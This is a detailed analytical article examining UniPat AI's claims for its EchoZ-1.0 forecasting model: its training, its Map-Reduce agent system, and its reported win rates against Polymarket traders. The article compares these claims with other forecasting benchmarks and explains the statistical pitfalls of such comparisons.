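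Rubrics have their clearest advantage on questions that take months or years to resolve, but the published experiments hardly test this. The training questions that Chai and colleagues wrote themselves resolved three to seven days after the forecast date, so using a rubric instead of waiting for the outcomes saved at most a week. Their Polymarket test used events due to resolve the next day.

### The missing experiment

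None of these papers compares a rubric with outcome rewards under the same conditions. Chai and colleagues used the rubric in all their reinforcement learning, while Ye and colleagues and Han and colleagues used only outcomes. The improvements can't be compared across papers because the base models, questions and search tools differ. A weak base model, such as one that starts near 0.25, also has more room to improve.

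A direct test would give two copies of one model the same open questions, search tools, agent system, training algorithm and number of attempts. One copy would learn from rubric grades and the other from Brier scores after the events resolved. A third could learn from both. Each version would need several training runs, since performance can depend a lot on details other than the reward, as it did with PPO and GRPO. The researchers would then compare Brier scores on later questions that none of the copies had seen.

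*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a controlled comparison of five versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120b, each rewarded for outcomes under a different scoring rule. The one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the smallest calibration error. The comparison did not include a version trained on rubric grades, which would have tested UniPat's idea.

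A fair test would also compare the two models both after training on the same number of questions and after training for the same amount of time. UniPat's claim is partly about speed, and the outcome-trained model has to wait longer for its rewards, so the rubric-trained model can learn from more questions in the same time. The test would have to use UniPat's own rubrics, because a rubric written by researchers in Shanghai may be better or worse than one that UniPat found by automated search.

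## How much of the result comes from the model, and how much from the agent system around it?

EchoZ-1.0's Elo rating on the leaderboard reflects both the model's training, which uses rubrics and outcomes, and its agent system, the software that lets the model search, split up a task and combine the results. Machine Heart lists the agent system as part of Train-on-Future, although it operates when the model forecasts.

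### How EchoZ-1.0 makes a forecast

The agent system uses a method called Map-Reduce, named after a technique for processing large datasets across many computers. In the Map step, it splits the question into sub-questions that overlap as little as possible, and several agents research them in parallel. In the Reduce step, it combines their findings, resolves contradictions and produces a probability for each outcome. According to Machine Heart, the cycle can repeat until the "reasoning depth stabilizes". The article doesn't define this, but one simple rule would be to stop when another round barely changes the forecast.

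In an invented example, a customer asks on 1 May whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve a drug by 30 June. For that to happen, the trial results must satisfy the FDA, the factory must pass inspection, and the decision must come on time. A separate agent researches each condition. The agents estimate the chances at 90%, 90% and 95%, the last because the FDA's deadline is 20 June. If the three conditions are independent, the chance of approval by 30 June is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

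But the agent researching the trials has also found that the company sent the FDA more data in April. A major late submission can extend the deadline by three months, so the 20 June date may be wrong. The system starts a second round to check. It finds no announcement of an extension, but estimates a 35% chance of one. With an extension, the chance of a decision by 30 June is only 10%. The chance of a timely decision therefore falls to 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.65, and the forecast falls to 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.53. A third round finds nothing new, and the system stops.

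The result depends heavily on how the system combines the findings. Averaging 90%, 90% and 65% would give 82%, which is far too high when all three conditions must hold. Averaging makes more sense if every agent estimates the chance of the whole event, as in an outside developer's imitation of Echo listed on SkillsMP. The imitation weights each agent's estimate by the agent's stated confidence, among other things, and has to explain any disagreement of more than 15 percentage points. UniPat has not published its own rule for combining findings.

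Extra rounds don't always help. If all the agents run on the same model and read the same mistaken article, they may agree on a wrong answer, and the forecast will look settled.

### What the API would return

For the drug question, the planned API would return a 53% probability of approval by the deadline. It would rank the evidence by weight, probably with the April submission near the top. The counterfactual analysis would show the forecast falling to 8% if the company announced an extension and rising to 77% if it confirmed the original date. The signals to monitor might include the company's announcements and the results of the factory inspection.

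A customer could check whether these numbers support the forecast. With a 35% chance of an extension, the two scenarios average 0.35 × 8% + 0.65 × 77% = 53%, which matches the forecast. Passing this check doesn't show that the forecast is accurate, because a language model can pick a number first and write a consistent explanation afterwards.

### What the other models had to work with

UniPat AI says EchoZ-1.0 searches for information, reads news and queries data on its own. Neither the company's release on The Block nor Machine Heart's article describes the search tools, prompts or reasoning settings of the other 11 models, or mentions whether they also used Map-Reduce. Point-aligned matches control for when predictions are made, but not for the tools each model uses.

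The rivals probably had some access to news. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had to forecast events in March from older training data, and would have been unlikely to finish only two points behind a model that could search. But if Gemini had only a search tool and a single prompt, Map-Reduce could account for EchoZ-1.0's whole lead. Without Map-Reduce, EchoZ-1.0 might even be the weaker forecaster.

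This question matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to copy Train-on-Future, but less to an API customer, who would be buying the model and the agent system together.

### Nine months of progress

Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasters and enters its own simple bots to compare language models on equal terms. In spring 2026, it ranked 65 of these bots, all using the same prompt. The best-scoring bots got their research from a news service called AskNews. Metaculus prompts the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, then give a probability. The model doesn't divide the question into parts or send out agents.

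Metaculus scores the bots against one another. On a yes-or-no question, the peer score is

100 × ln(p / g)

where p is the probability a bot gave to the actual outcome and g is the geometric mean of the other bots' probabilities. A bot that gave 77% when the others gave 70% scores 9.5.

A model's settings can affect this score even when the prompt stays the same. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 8.94 points with a large reasoning allowance and 6.20 without it. GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62 on its high reasoning setting and 6.47 otherwise. The confidence intervals overlap, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but UniPat had to choose a reasoning setting for every rival it tested.

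The simple bots also help show what an agent system adds. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best agent systems beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. The best language models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so this lead equalled roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. Metaculus' *FutureEval* puts the figure at around nine months, "but only on top of the right model". The estimate is for good agent systems and may be somewhat high even for those, because top finishers tend to have been lucky as well as good.

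Single-prompt bots have since fallen further behind. Metaculus reports that its best one finished 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Better agent systems are only part of the reason, since the best single-prompt bot in spring used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey used the newer GPT-5.4.

There is less evidence for Map-Reduce in particular. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research processes in parallel, but Metaculus doesn't claim that this is why it won. In its survey of bot makers, Metaculus found a correlation of 0.24 between researching sub-questions and a higher score. With 41 bots, a single tested correlation would need to be about 0.31 to be statistically significant. Metaculus tested 33 features, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests.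 The survey therefore can't show whether splitting up questions helps, and it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### One model in six agent systems

*Evolving with Open Worlds*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at Renmin University of China, IQuest Research and Nanyang Technological University, provides a more controlled comparison. The researchers built a forecasting system called EvoForesight and tested its agent system, Branchus, against five others. ReAct is a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, MAS divides the work among several agents, and OpenClaw, DeerFlow and MiroFlow are more elaborate research systems.

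Every day, the researchers' software read news from 125 websites and wrote questions about events whose outcomes would be known the next day. All the agent systems received the same questions and the same external tools, and each of the five rivals used its official prompt. The table shows the expected percentage of wins against an average opponent.

| Agent system | Qwen3.8-Max | GPT-5.6-Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
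|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 47.9 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 42.0 |
| MAS | 51.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 | 41.6 |
| OpenClaw | 47.1 | 53.4 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| DeerFlow | 45.5 | – | 47.4 | 48.2 |
| MiroFlow | 50.6 | 40.7 | 53.9 | 46.0 |
| Branchus | 62.2 | 57.9 | 56.4 | 53.1 |

With Qwen3.8-Max, the score ranges from 45.5 to 62.2 depending on the agent system, a gap of 118 points on the standard Elo scale. Excluding Branchus, which the researchers designed for forecasting, the gap is still 42 points.

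Among the other five systems, the agent system mattered about as much as the model. On average, the best and worst systems were 9.6 percentage points apart when they used the same model, and the best and worst models were also 9.6 points apart within the same system.

Even when models all run in the same agent system, their ranking can depend on which system it is. Claude Opus 4.6 is last of the four models with MAS, 14.3 points behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 3.0 points ahead of DeepSeek with OpenClaw. If UniPat ran all 12 models in one system, its choice of system could have changed their order.

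Claude Opus 4.6 is also on UniPat's leaderboard, 17 points behind EchoZ-1.0. In the table, switching Claude from MAS to OpenClaw raises its rating by 67 Elo points. That gain can't be applied directly to Echo because it is based on plain wins, with numerical forecasts given half the weight, while Echo's matches use Brier scores.

The questions with a fixed set of answers allow a closer comparison. On those questions, the switch improved Claude's Brier score from 0.376 to 0.351 on the scale from 0 to 2, equivalent to an improvement of 0.0125 on the usual scale for yes-or-no questions. On the illustrative curve used earlier for Echo's matches, that corresponds to about 4 rating points at σ = 0.50 and about 20 at σ = 0.10. Both gains are larger than EchoZ-1.0's lead over Gemini, but only the 20-point gain is larger than its lead over Claude.

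Numerical questions also account for most of Branchus's advantage with Qwen3.8-Max. Branchus's error score on them was 0.737, while the next best system's was 0.871. On the other questions, Branchus picked the right answer 72.3% of the time, compared with 71.9% for both OpenClaw and DeerFlow. The results table has no confidence intervals, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Like UniPat, the researchers wrote the questions and entered their own system. Branchus had notes on useful websites and methods for particular kinds of question, some written by hand and others drawn from its earlier forecasts. These notes may have given it an advantage on questions from the same generator. But Branchus also came first in three consecutive weekly evaluations on FutureX, which other researchers run, and remained among the strongest systems in the fourth.

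In one of those FutureX rankings, from August, an entry using Qwen-3-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, came third with an average score of 51.67. GPT-5.5 with a search tool came ninth with 44.74. The entrants may have trained the smaller model for forecasting, so its higher score may not come entirely from the agent system.

### Searching first, predicting later

EvoForesight's design offers another way to avoid data leakage. Branchus has a search team and a prediction team, both made up of AI agents. While a question is open, one member of the search team divides up the work, another looks for sources, and a third checks their quality. The system saves everything they find. The prediction team works only from the saved material and can't search the web.

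After the event, the researchers can train the prediction team on the outcome as many times as they like. A new web search would find the answer, but the saved evidence doesn't contain it. Training on the saved evidence therefore removes most of the leakage while still using outcomes as rewards.

The reward is 1 if the option with the highest probability turns out to be right and 0 otherwise. A correct forecast earns the same reward at 51% as at 99%, so this reward doesn't directly train the model to be calibrated. Training raised accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points on each of two models. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash to imitate successful forecasts. Its Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, improved from 0.651 to 0.630 over two rounds.

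The researchers have a language model grade each search team member's work against rubrics, without seeing the outcome. The system then turns good decisions and recurring mistakes into written advice for future searches, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Advice drawn from 262 past forecasts lowered Branchus's Brier score from 0.135 to 0.122, and the first 88 forecasts provided more than half of the improvement.

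With the advice, the agents needed 44% fewer tool calls on familiar questions written from a fixed template, and their forecasts were at least as accurate as before. On unfamiliar, more varied questions, they made 13% more calls, and their average error on numerical answers fell from 3.40% to 2.31%. An agent system can therefore improve considerably without any change to the model.

### How to separate the two in Echo

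UniPat could use the same division to test EchoZ-1.0 by saving the evidence Map-Reduce finds for each question and giving it to EchoZ-1.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. None of the models would search, so differences in their scores would come from how well they judge the evidence.

That test would miss any skill EchoZ-1.0 has in finding evidence. UniPat could measure this too by running EchoZ-1.0 and Gemini in two setups, one with Map-Reduce and one with a single prompt and an ordinary search tool. If EchoZ-1.0 led only when it alone had Map-Reduce, the published lead would come from the software. If it led Gemini in both setups, that would be much better evidence that the lead comes from the model.

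Outsiders can't run EchoZ-1.0, but they could do part of this with Gemini. They would first have to adapt the imitation on SkillsMP and remove the step that gives the agents the current Polymarket price. They could then have Gemini forecast Echo's open questions with it and compare the results with the forecasts that UniPat publishes for EchoZ-1.0.

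## Did EchoZ-1.0 beat human traders on Polymarket?

UniPat compared EchoZ-1.0 with Polymarket on three groups of questions. According to Machine Heart, the model won 63.2% of comparisons in politics and governance, 59.3% on forecasts more than seven days ahead, and 57.9% where "human confidence" was between 55% and 70%. A question can belong to all three groups. Machine Heart also reports that EchoZ-1.0's Elo rating was significantly higher than that of Polymarket's traders as a group, but doesn't give the traders' rating.

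### Wins, alignment and accuracy

Machine Heart describes the three figures as win rates based on the Brier score. In a plain win rate, a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.3.

In its GlobeNewswire release, UniPat AI calls the same figures an "alignment rate", which it doesn't define. BriefGlance's *AI Super-Forecaster* (2026) then presented the 63.2% as "predictive accuracy". That would be a poor result if accuracy means how often a forecaster gives the right answer a probability above 50%. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studied every Polymarket trade up to September 2026 and found that 74% of yes-or-no markets resolved No, so someone who always answered "no" would have been right 74% of the time. Polymarket has reported that its own prices are 90.4% accurate one month before resolution. The win-rate reading makes more sense and is more favorable to EchoZ-1.0.

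Neither UniPat nor Machine Heart explains how UniPat converted Polymarket's prices into a forecast. When EchoZ-1.0's forecast is close to the market price, the choice of price can decide which one wins. Suppose the best offer to buy a contract is 58 cents, the best offer to sell is 62 cents, and EchoZ-1.0 forecasts 60%. If UniPat uses the last trade and it was at 58 cents, EchoZ-1.0 wins if the event happens. If it was at 62 cents, EchoZ-1.0 wins if the event doesn't happen.

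### Winning more often with worse forecasts

Suppose the market price is 60%, EchoZ-1.0 forecasts 70%, and events of this kind happen 63.2% of the time. The model wins whenever the event happens, so it wins 63.2% of the comparisons. The average Brier scores are

- market: 0.632 × 0.40² + 0.368 × 0.60² = 0.2336
- model: 0.632 × 0.30² + 0.368 × 0.70² = 0.2372

The model wins almost two thirds of the time, but its average score is worse by about 0.004 because it loses by larger margins than it wins.

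More generally, let b be the market price, p a higher forecast from the model, and q the true probability. The model's expected Brier score minus the market's is

(p − q)² − (b − q)² = (p − b)(p + b − 2q)

This is negative, meaning that the model does better, only if q is above the midpoint between the two forecasts, which is 65% in the example. But the model wins most comparisons whenever q is above 50%, so if q is between 50% and 65%, it has the better win rate despite making worse forecasts.

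### Leaning towards the favourite

The 57.9% win rate comes from markets with a human confidence of 55–70%, which most likely refers to the price of the favourite (the more likely answer). If these prices are well calibrated and spread evenly over the range, the favourites win about 62.5% of the time. A forecaster who knew nothing about the events could then win about 62.5% of the comparisons, more than EchoZ-1.0 did, by copying every price and adding one percentage point to the favourite.

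A low win rate doesn't rule out skill either. Suppose every favourite has a price of 62.5%, but the true chance is 72.5% for half of them and 52.5% for the other half. The market is well calibrated overall, although it can't tell the two halves apart. Three forecasters would do as follows against it:

| Forecaster | Win rate | Average Brier score compared with the market |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 point to every favourite | 62.5% | 0.0001 worse |
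| Adds 10 points to every favourite | 62.5% | 0.0100 worse |
| Knows the true chances | 60.0% | 0.0100 better |

The perfect forecaster has the lowest win rate because it sometimes must forecast below the market price for an event that is still more likely than not to happen. EchoZ-1.0's 57.9% win rate could come from considerable skill, but a forecaster with no information could also achieve it by leaning towards the favourite 82% of the time and away from it otherwise.

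UniPat AI claims that the model's advantage over humans grows as they become less certain. But of the three published figures, the one for uncertain markets is the lowest. To support the claim, the company would have to publish the win rate in markets where traders were confident.

On political questions, an uninformed forecaster could often beat the market by always giving a slightly lower probability of "yes". In Le's (2026) data for *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, only 30.7% of Polymarket politics contracts resolved Yes, so this forecaster would have won 69.3% of the comparisons, against EchoZ-1.0's 63.2%. UniPat's questions may have a different mix of outcomes, but without knowing that mix, we can't use 50% as the benchmark for a win rate.

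### A bias that a formula could correct

Leaning towards the favourite can also improve the forecasts, because Polymarket's prices aren't perfectly calibrated. Le found that political prices on both exchanges were too close to 50%. He measured this with a slope, which is 1 for well-calibrated prices and higher when prices are too close to 50%. If there is no other bias, the true odds are the market's odds raised to the power of the slope. The average slope for politics on Polymarket was 1.45. At that slope, a price of 70 cents, or odds of 2.33 to 1, implies true odds of about 3.4 to 1, which is a 77% chance.

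A forecaster who replaced 70% with 77% in these markets would win 77% of the comparisons and improve the average Brier score by about 0.005. The bias was generally larger for forecasts further ahead. On Kalshi, the average slope across all subjects and trade sizes was 0.99 in the last hour before the close and 1.32 when the close was more than a month away.

EchoZ-1.0's two highest win rates are in politics and on forecasts more than a week ahead, where Le's correction would help most. The model's advantage over the price might therefore be real but come from making bolder forecasts. UniPat could test this by applying the correction to the Polymarket prices and comparing the corrected prices with EchoZ-1.0's forecasts. If the model still had the better Brier score, its forecasts would be adding information that isn't in the price.

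Other research finds a similar but smaller bias among near-certain favourites. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) calculates what buyers on Polymarket would have earned by holding their contracts until resolution. Purchases at 90 cents or more would have returned 0.83%, while purchases below 10 cents would have lost 19%, although the second estimate is very uncertain. The pattern held in politics and cryptocurrency but not in sports.

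Traders also leave more room for improvement on some subjects than on others. Fan and colleagues checked prices one day before the first news report of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes. Only 56% of the events had a price on the right side of 50%. For 51 scheduled central-bank decisions, the price was on the right side every time. UniPat names regulation and macroeconomics among the areas where its model's advantage matters most, but in macroeconomics traders leave very little room for improvement, at least on interest-rate decisions a day ahead.

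### How many questions?

UniPat's releases and Machine Heart's article give the win rates without the number of comparisons or the average Brier scores. The 63.2% win rate could come from winning 12 of 19 comparisons, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 81%. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the interval would be about 60% to 66%.

Even a large collection of questions can contain few on politics. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested language models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Of the 1,501 recent questions that Claude Opus 4.6 answered, 64 were about politics. A win rate of 63.2% on 64 questions would have a confidence interval of about 51% to 74%.

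Related contracts reduce the amount of evidence further. A week before the American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, 25 Polymarket contracts were still open on whether the United States would strike by various dates. The strike resolved 18 of them as Yes, and the other seven, which had earlier deadlines, resolved No. A forecaster who forecast one percentage point above the market price on all 25 would have won 72% of the comparisons from a single judgement.

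Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of unlikely outcomes on Polymarket, across all subjects, lost 6.3% when each contract counted equally but gained 4.1% when each event did. The two methods can differ because an event can have several contracts. Political events have about four on average, and one has 70. UniPat doesn't say which unit it used for its win rates.

Li and colleagues report an average Brier score (0.192 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the recent questions), the score from always forecasting the overall share of Yes outcomes (0.216), and confidence intervals, all of which are missing from EchoZ-1.0's comparison with human traders. Their models had no search tool, and the study didn't compare them with market prices, so its scores can't substitute for EchoZ-1.0's. Companies publish such figures too. Lightning Rod, which trained the model in *Future-as-Label*, reports in *Prediction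 Market Betting* that its forecaster averaged 0.199 on 251 live Polymarket questions, against 0.207 for GPT-5. For EchoZ-1.0, the average difference from the market price, with a confidence interval that accounts for related questions, would be more informative than all three win rates.

### Five agents for one week

UniPat AI also reports that four of its five trading agents made a profit in a week of trading on Polymarket. It doesn't disclose the returns, the stakes, the number of trades or the dates.

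If five traders each have an even chance of a profitable week and trade independently, at least four will make a profit 6 times out of 32, or 19% of the time. UniPat's agents all used the same model, so they probably made similar forecasts and may have bought many of the same contracts. If four of them held identical positions, those four would gain or lose together, so the chance that at least four agents made a profit would be 50%.

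One outcome can affect a whole group of traders in this way. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that 33.7% of traders from strongly Democratic US zip codes made a profit on election markets, compared with 50.6% of those from strongly Republican ones. These shares depend on which candidate won, so the paper also compares how often each group's positions won with the win rate implied by the prices they paid. UniPat could do the same for its agents. If they paid an average of 70 cents per contract and 75% of the contracts won, that would be better evidence than a count of profitable agents, provided there were enough contracts.

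An even chance of profit may also be too low a benchmark. Someone who buys one contract at a fair price of 95 cents has a 95% chance of gaining 5 cents and a 5% chance of losing 95 cents, so the expected profit is zero. Yet if five traders each bought a different, unrelated contract at that price, there would be a 98% chance that at least four of them made a profit. Judging traders' performance therefore requires knowing the size of their gains and losses.

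A week is also a short time for telling a skilled trader from a lucky one. Suppose an agent pays 60 cents for contracts that win 63% of the time, for an average return of 5% before fees. It would take about 1,600 independent trades to have an 80% chance of detecting that skill, with a 5% false-positive rate. The five agents might have made that many trades in a week, but probably not on that many unrelated events.

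### Other models with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial, in which six AI models each got $10,000 to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their capital. From 9 February, the same models could also trade on Polymarket with real money. They did much better there, but none made a profit, and one made no trades. The table shows the other five. The win rate is the share of positions held to resolution that made money.

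| Model | Trades on Polymarket | Win rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 18 | 71.4% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 127 | 43.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 33.3% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 155 | 14.3% | −1.81% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95 | 10.5% | −0.09% |

The model with the highest win rate had the second-worst return, and the one with the lowest win rate came closest to breaking even. These win rates and UniPat's Brier-score comparisons both ignore how much the model gains or loses each time. The 71.4% also comes from very few positions, either 5 out of 7 or 10 out of 14, since there were only 18 trades.

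The Grok model's results on Kalshi show how misleading a good week can be. A press release about the last week of January could have described it as a very successful trader. By 6 February, after 17 days of correct forecasts on weather and financial markets, its account had grown by 15.5%. Five days later, several related positions lost money at once, and the account fell 9% in a single session. It finished the trial down 20.0%.

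Two of EchoZ-1.0's closest rivals joined for the final three days, trading simulated money. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%. Zhang and colleagues warn that three days are too few for any statistical conclusion, and a week is not much better.

The losses don't show that EchoZ-1.0 would also lose money. The six models had a basic search tool and a common prompt, but no agent system designed for forecasting. Between 71% and 97% of each model's resolved positions on Kalshi were about the weather, while UniPat reports its best result on politics questions.

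But the trial shows why a better forecast may not make money. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between the best buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. If a contract can be bought at 62 cents and sold at 58, a model that correctly estimates a 61% chance is more accurate than the 60% midpoint. A trader using that model would still lose a cent on average by buying and three cents by selling, and would do better to wait for a better price.

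### The three published forecasts

UniPat AI presents the three forecasts from 18 March, on Nvidia, ether and the Oklahoma City Thunder, under the heading "How Did It Make Money?", but doesn't claim that the agents traded on them. The release omits the Polymarket prices at the time and the outcomes, although the Nvidia and ether questions had closed on 31 March, more than a week before it came out. UniPat says its website lists the results.

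Without the market prices, EchoZ-1.0's forecasts can't show that it beat traders. If Nvidia stayed in first place, EchoZ-1.0's 98% forecast would be more accurate than a market price of 97% but less accurate than one of 99%. Even a trader who knew the chance was 98% would expect to earn only one cent per contract after paying 97 cents.

Simple calculations show roughly how difficult the questions were. Option prices implied a 2% move, which even for a company worth $5 trillion is only $100 billion, a seventh of Nvidia's lead. To overtake Nvidia, a rival would have needed an extraordinary rise in its own value or an extraordinary fall in Nvidia's.

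Ether stood at about $2,300, and its record was $4,957. If its price typically varied by 75% a year, a normal swing over 13 days would be about 14%. Reaching the record would have taken a rise more than five times as large, even on the logarithmic scale that such models use. Cryptocurrency prices jump more often than this simple model predicts, but EchoZ-1.0's 99% forecast of no record was still cautious. A trader who put that chance at 99.9% would have beaten EchoZ-1.0 if ether didn't set a record.

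The basketball forecast was less certain. The Thunder had 54 wins and 15 losses, a three-game lead over the San Antonio Spurs, and a magic number of 11, so any combination of 11 Thunder wins and Spurs losses would secure first place. The Spurs must therefore have had 51 wins and 18 losses, and each team had 13 games left. If each team kept winning at its current rate and games were independent, the chance of reaching 11 would be 92%.

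EchoZ-1.0 forecast 89.9%, after also accounting for the Spurs' remaining schedule, which was the hardest in the league. That is reasonable, but the standings alone lead to almost the same number. Questions on which the model's forecast differed greatly from the market's would demonstrate its skill much better.

### Why most traders lose

UniPat AI introduces its results by claiming that over 90% of Polymarket traders lose money over time. It credits the figure to Dune Analytics, a service for analysing blockchain data, but doesn't say which analysis it comes from.

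UniPat is right that most traders lose money, but published estimates of the share who lose are lower than its figure. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) covers 588 million trades. It found that 68.8% of users had lost money since 2022, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. Three of the researchers gave a more favourable estimate in *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), that about 40% of users had made a profit. In *Polymarket and the House That Always Wins*, the blogger stevenc81 cites an analysis of Dune data that puts the share of losers at 84%. The estimates may differ because they cover different periods or treat open positions and small accounts differently.

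Most people who bet or trade speculatively commonly lose money. For example, Advisor Perspectives' *Polymarket's Losers Discovering Age-Old Truth* (2026) reports that 97% of Brazilian futures traders who persisted for more than 300 days lost money. A market's prices can still be good forecasts when most of its traders lose money.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and a professional trader offers to sell contracts at 61 cents and buy them at 59, so the midpoint matches the true probability. Casual traders who accept either offer lose an average of one cent per contract to the professional. After 100 independent trades each, about 58% of them would be behind, and after 10,000, about 98% would be.

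Bets on unlikely events have a similar effect. If a contract costs 5 cents and the event has a 5% chance, the price is accurate, but 95% of people who buy one such contract lose their money. According to Edelstein's article *Study* (2026), which covers an earlier version of Akey and colleagues' paper, 63% of Polymarket users' trades were at prices below 10 cents or above 90. The same research found that prices were close to the actual frequencies. Events priced at 30 cents happened about 30% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents about 80%.

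Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful ones accept existing offers. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds* describes another study, which attributes much of the accuracy of Polymarket's prices to 3.14% of its accounts. The prices therefore reflect a small, skilled group's judgement much more than the typical user's.

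UniPat's headline about beating human traders could mean that EchoZ-1.0 beat most traders on Polymarket or that it beat the market price. A forecaster can be more accurate than most traders and still less accurate than the price, because most traders are too. The win rates appear to compare EchoZ-1.0 with the price, which is the harder test, so the missing average Brier scores matter even more.

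## How do EchoZ-1.0 and its rivals do on other forecasting tests?

EchoZ-1.0 does not seem to have entered any of the four main forecasting tests that other organisations run: FutureEval, ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and FutureX. It could have entered under another name, since ForecastBench accepts anonymous teams and many bots on Metaculus have invented names. But a company that wants to sell forecasts would have a strong reason to publicise a good result.

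Metaculus's bot tournaments are easy to enter. The main one stays open to newcomers, and a smaller one, MiniBench, starts every two weeks. UniPat's rivals appear on these tests, so readers can compare UniPat's ranking with others.

### Who runs the tests

FutureEval belongs to Metaculus, whose staff write and select the questions. It includes a leaderboard of language models that all use the same short prompt, and a seasonal tournament in which developers enter their own bots for a share of $50,000. In spring 2026, 56% of the tournament questions were yes-or-no, 31% asked for a number and 13% were multiple choice, according to Metaculus. Each question stayed open to bots for only 90 minutes, so nobody could gain by waiting for more news. Echo's point-aligned matches are also meant to prevent that advantage. The scores are logarithmic and measure each forecaster against the others. For a human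 baseline, ten "Pros", professional forecasters with excellent records on the site, answer about 100 of the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates its "dataset" questions from records such as share prices and conflict statistics. Epoch AI describes the scoring as a Brier Index, adjusted for question difficulty, on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Published pairs of scores fit the formula

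index = 100 × (1 − √Brier)

so a Brier score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70. The human baselines are superforecasters and the general public.

Prophet Arena, from the University of Chicago's SIGMA Lab, selects heavily traded events from Kalshi and collects news about them. Each model gives a probability for every possible outcome and explains its reasoning, and the organisers score it on several measures. Given the same news, models' forecasts of the chance that AI regulation would become federal law before 2026 ranged from 35% to 75%, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute. Market prices serve as the human comparison. In one case, o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the market gave it 11%. Toronto won, so a bet at the market price would have paid about nine times the stake.

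FutureX tests whole agents, with search and other tools. Because the entries combine models with different agent systems, it is less useful for ranking the models themselves. ByteDance's Seed group developed it with several universities, and their long-term aim is an agent that performs as well as professional analysts. *FutureX* (Zeng et al., 2026) evaluated 25 models and agents, and *FutureX-Pro* (2026) extends the test to finance, retail, public health and natural disasters.

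### The same rivals in a different order

UniPat placed Gemini 3.1 Pro 15 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and published no rating for GPT-5.2. Few tests include these exact versions, so the table also uses closely related models. It adds two tests by companies that sell forecasts. BTF-2 is FutureSearch's earlier set of 1,417 past questions, and Lightning Rod's test uses Polymarket questions that resolved in the first quarter of 2026.

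| Test | Gemini | Claude Opus | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo, Elo rating (higher is better) | 3.1 Pro: 1032.2 | 4.6: 1017.2 | 5.2: not published |
| BTF-2, Brier score (lower is better) | 3.1 Pro: 0.141 | 4.6: 0.130 | 5.4: 0.152 |
| Lightning Rod's test, Brier score (lower is better) | 3.1 Pro: 0.190 | 4.6: 0.193 | 5.4: 0.178 |
| FutureEval leaderboard, skill score (higher is better) | 3 Pro: 18.0 | 4.5: 19.5 | 5.2: 13.4 |
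| Prophet Arena, rank | 3 Pro: 2nd | 4.5: 4th or lower | 5.2: 3rd |

Each company's model leads the other two on at least one test. Even Metaculus's own results differ when the prompt is the same. Claude Opus 4.5 led the language models in one snapshot of the FutureEval leaderboard but was not among the top 12 of Metaculus's own bots in the spring tournament, where GPT-5.1 came first.

Some of these differences, such as Gemini's 0.0024 lead over Claude in Lightning Rod's test, are too small to mean much. If the two models' forecasts typically differed by 15 percentage points, confirming that lead would take about 24,000 questions, according to the formula in *Foresight Arena*. But under the same assumption, Claude's 0.011 lead on BTF-2 is almost three times its standard error.

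GPT-5.4 has the best score of the three in Lightning Rod's test and the worst on BTF-2, possibly because it judges evidence well but researches poorly. Lightning Rod gave every model the same background material, while the BTF-2 agents had to find their own in a frozen copy of the web. FutureSearch also runs a test of web research, in which GPT-5.4 scored 0.351, compared with 0.553 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.478 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, GPT-5.4 was on a low reasoning setting and the other two were on high ones.

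Gemini also finished ahead of Claude on Prophet Arena, another test that gives models their background material. Their order on Echo would therefore make sense if UniPat gave the rival models a prepared set of news instead of letting them search. This is a guess, because UniPat has not said what tools those models had.

The scoring rule matters as well. FutureSearch's results divide each BTF-2 score into parts:

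Brier score = calibration error − refinement + a constant

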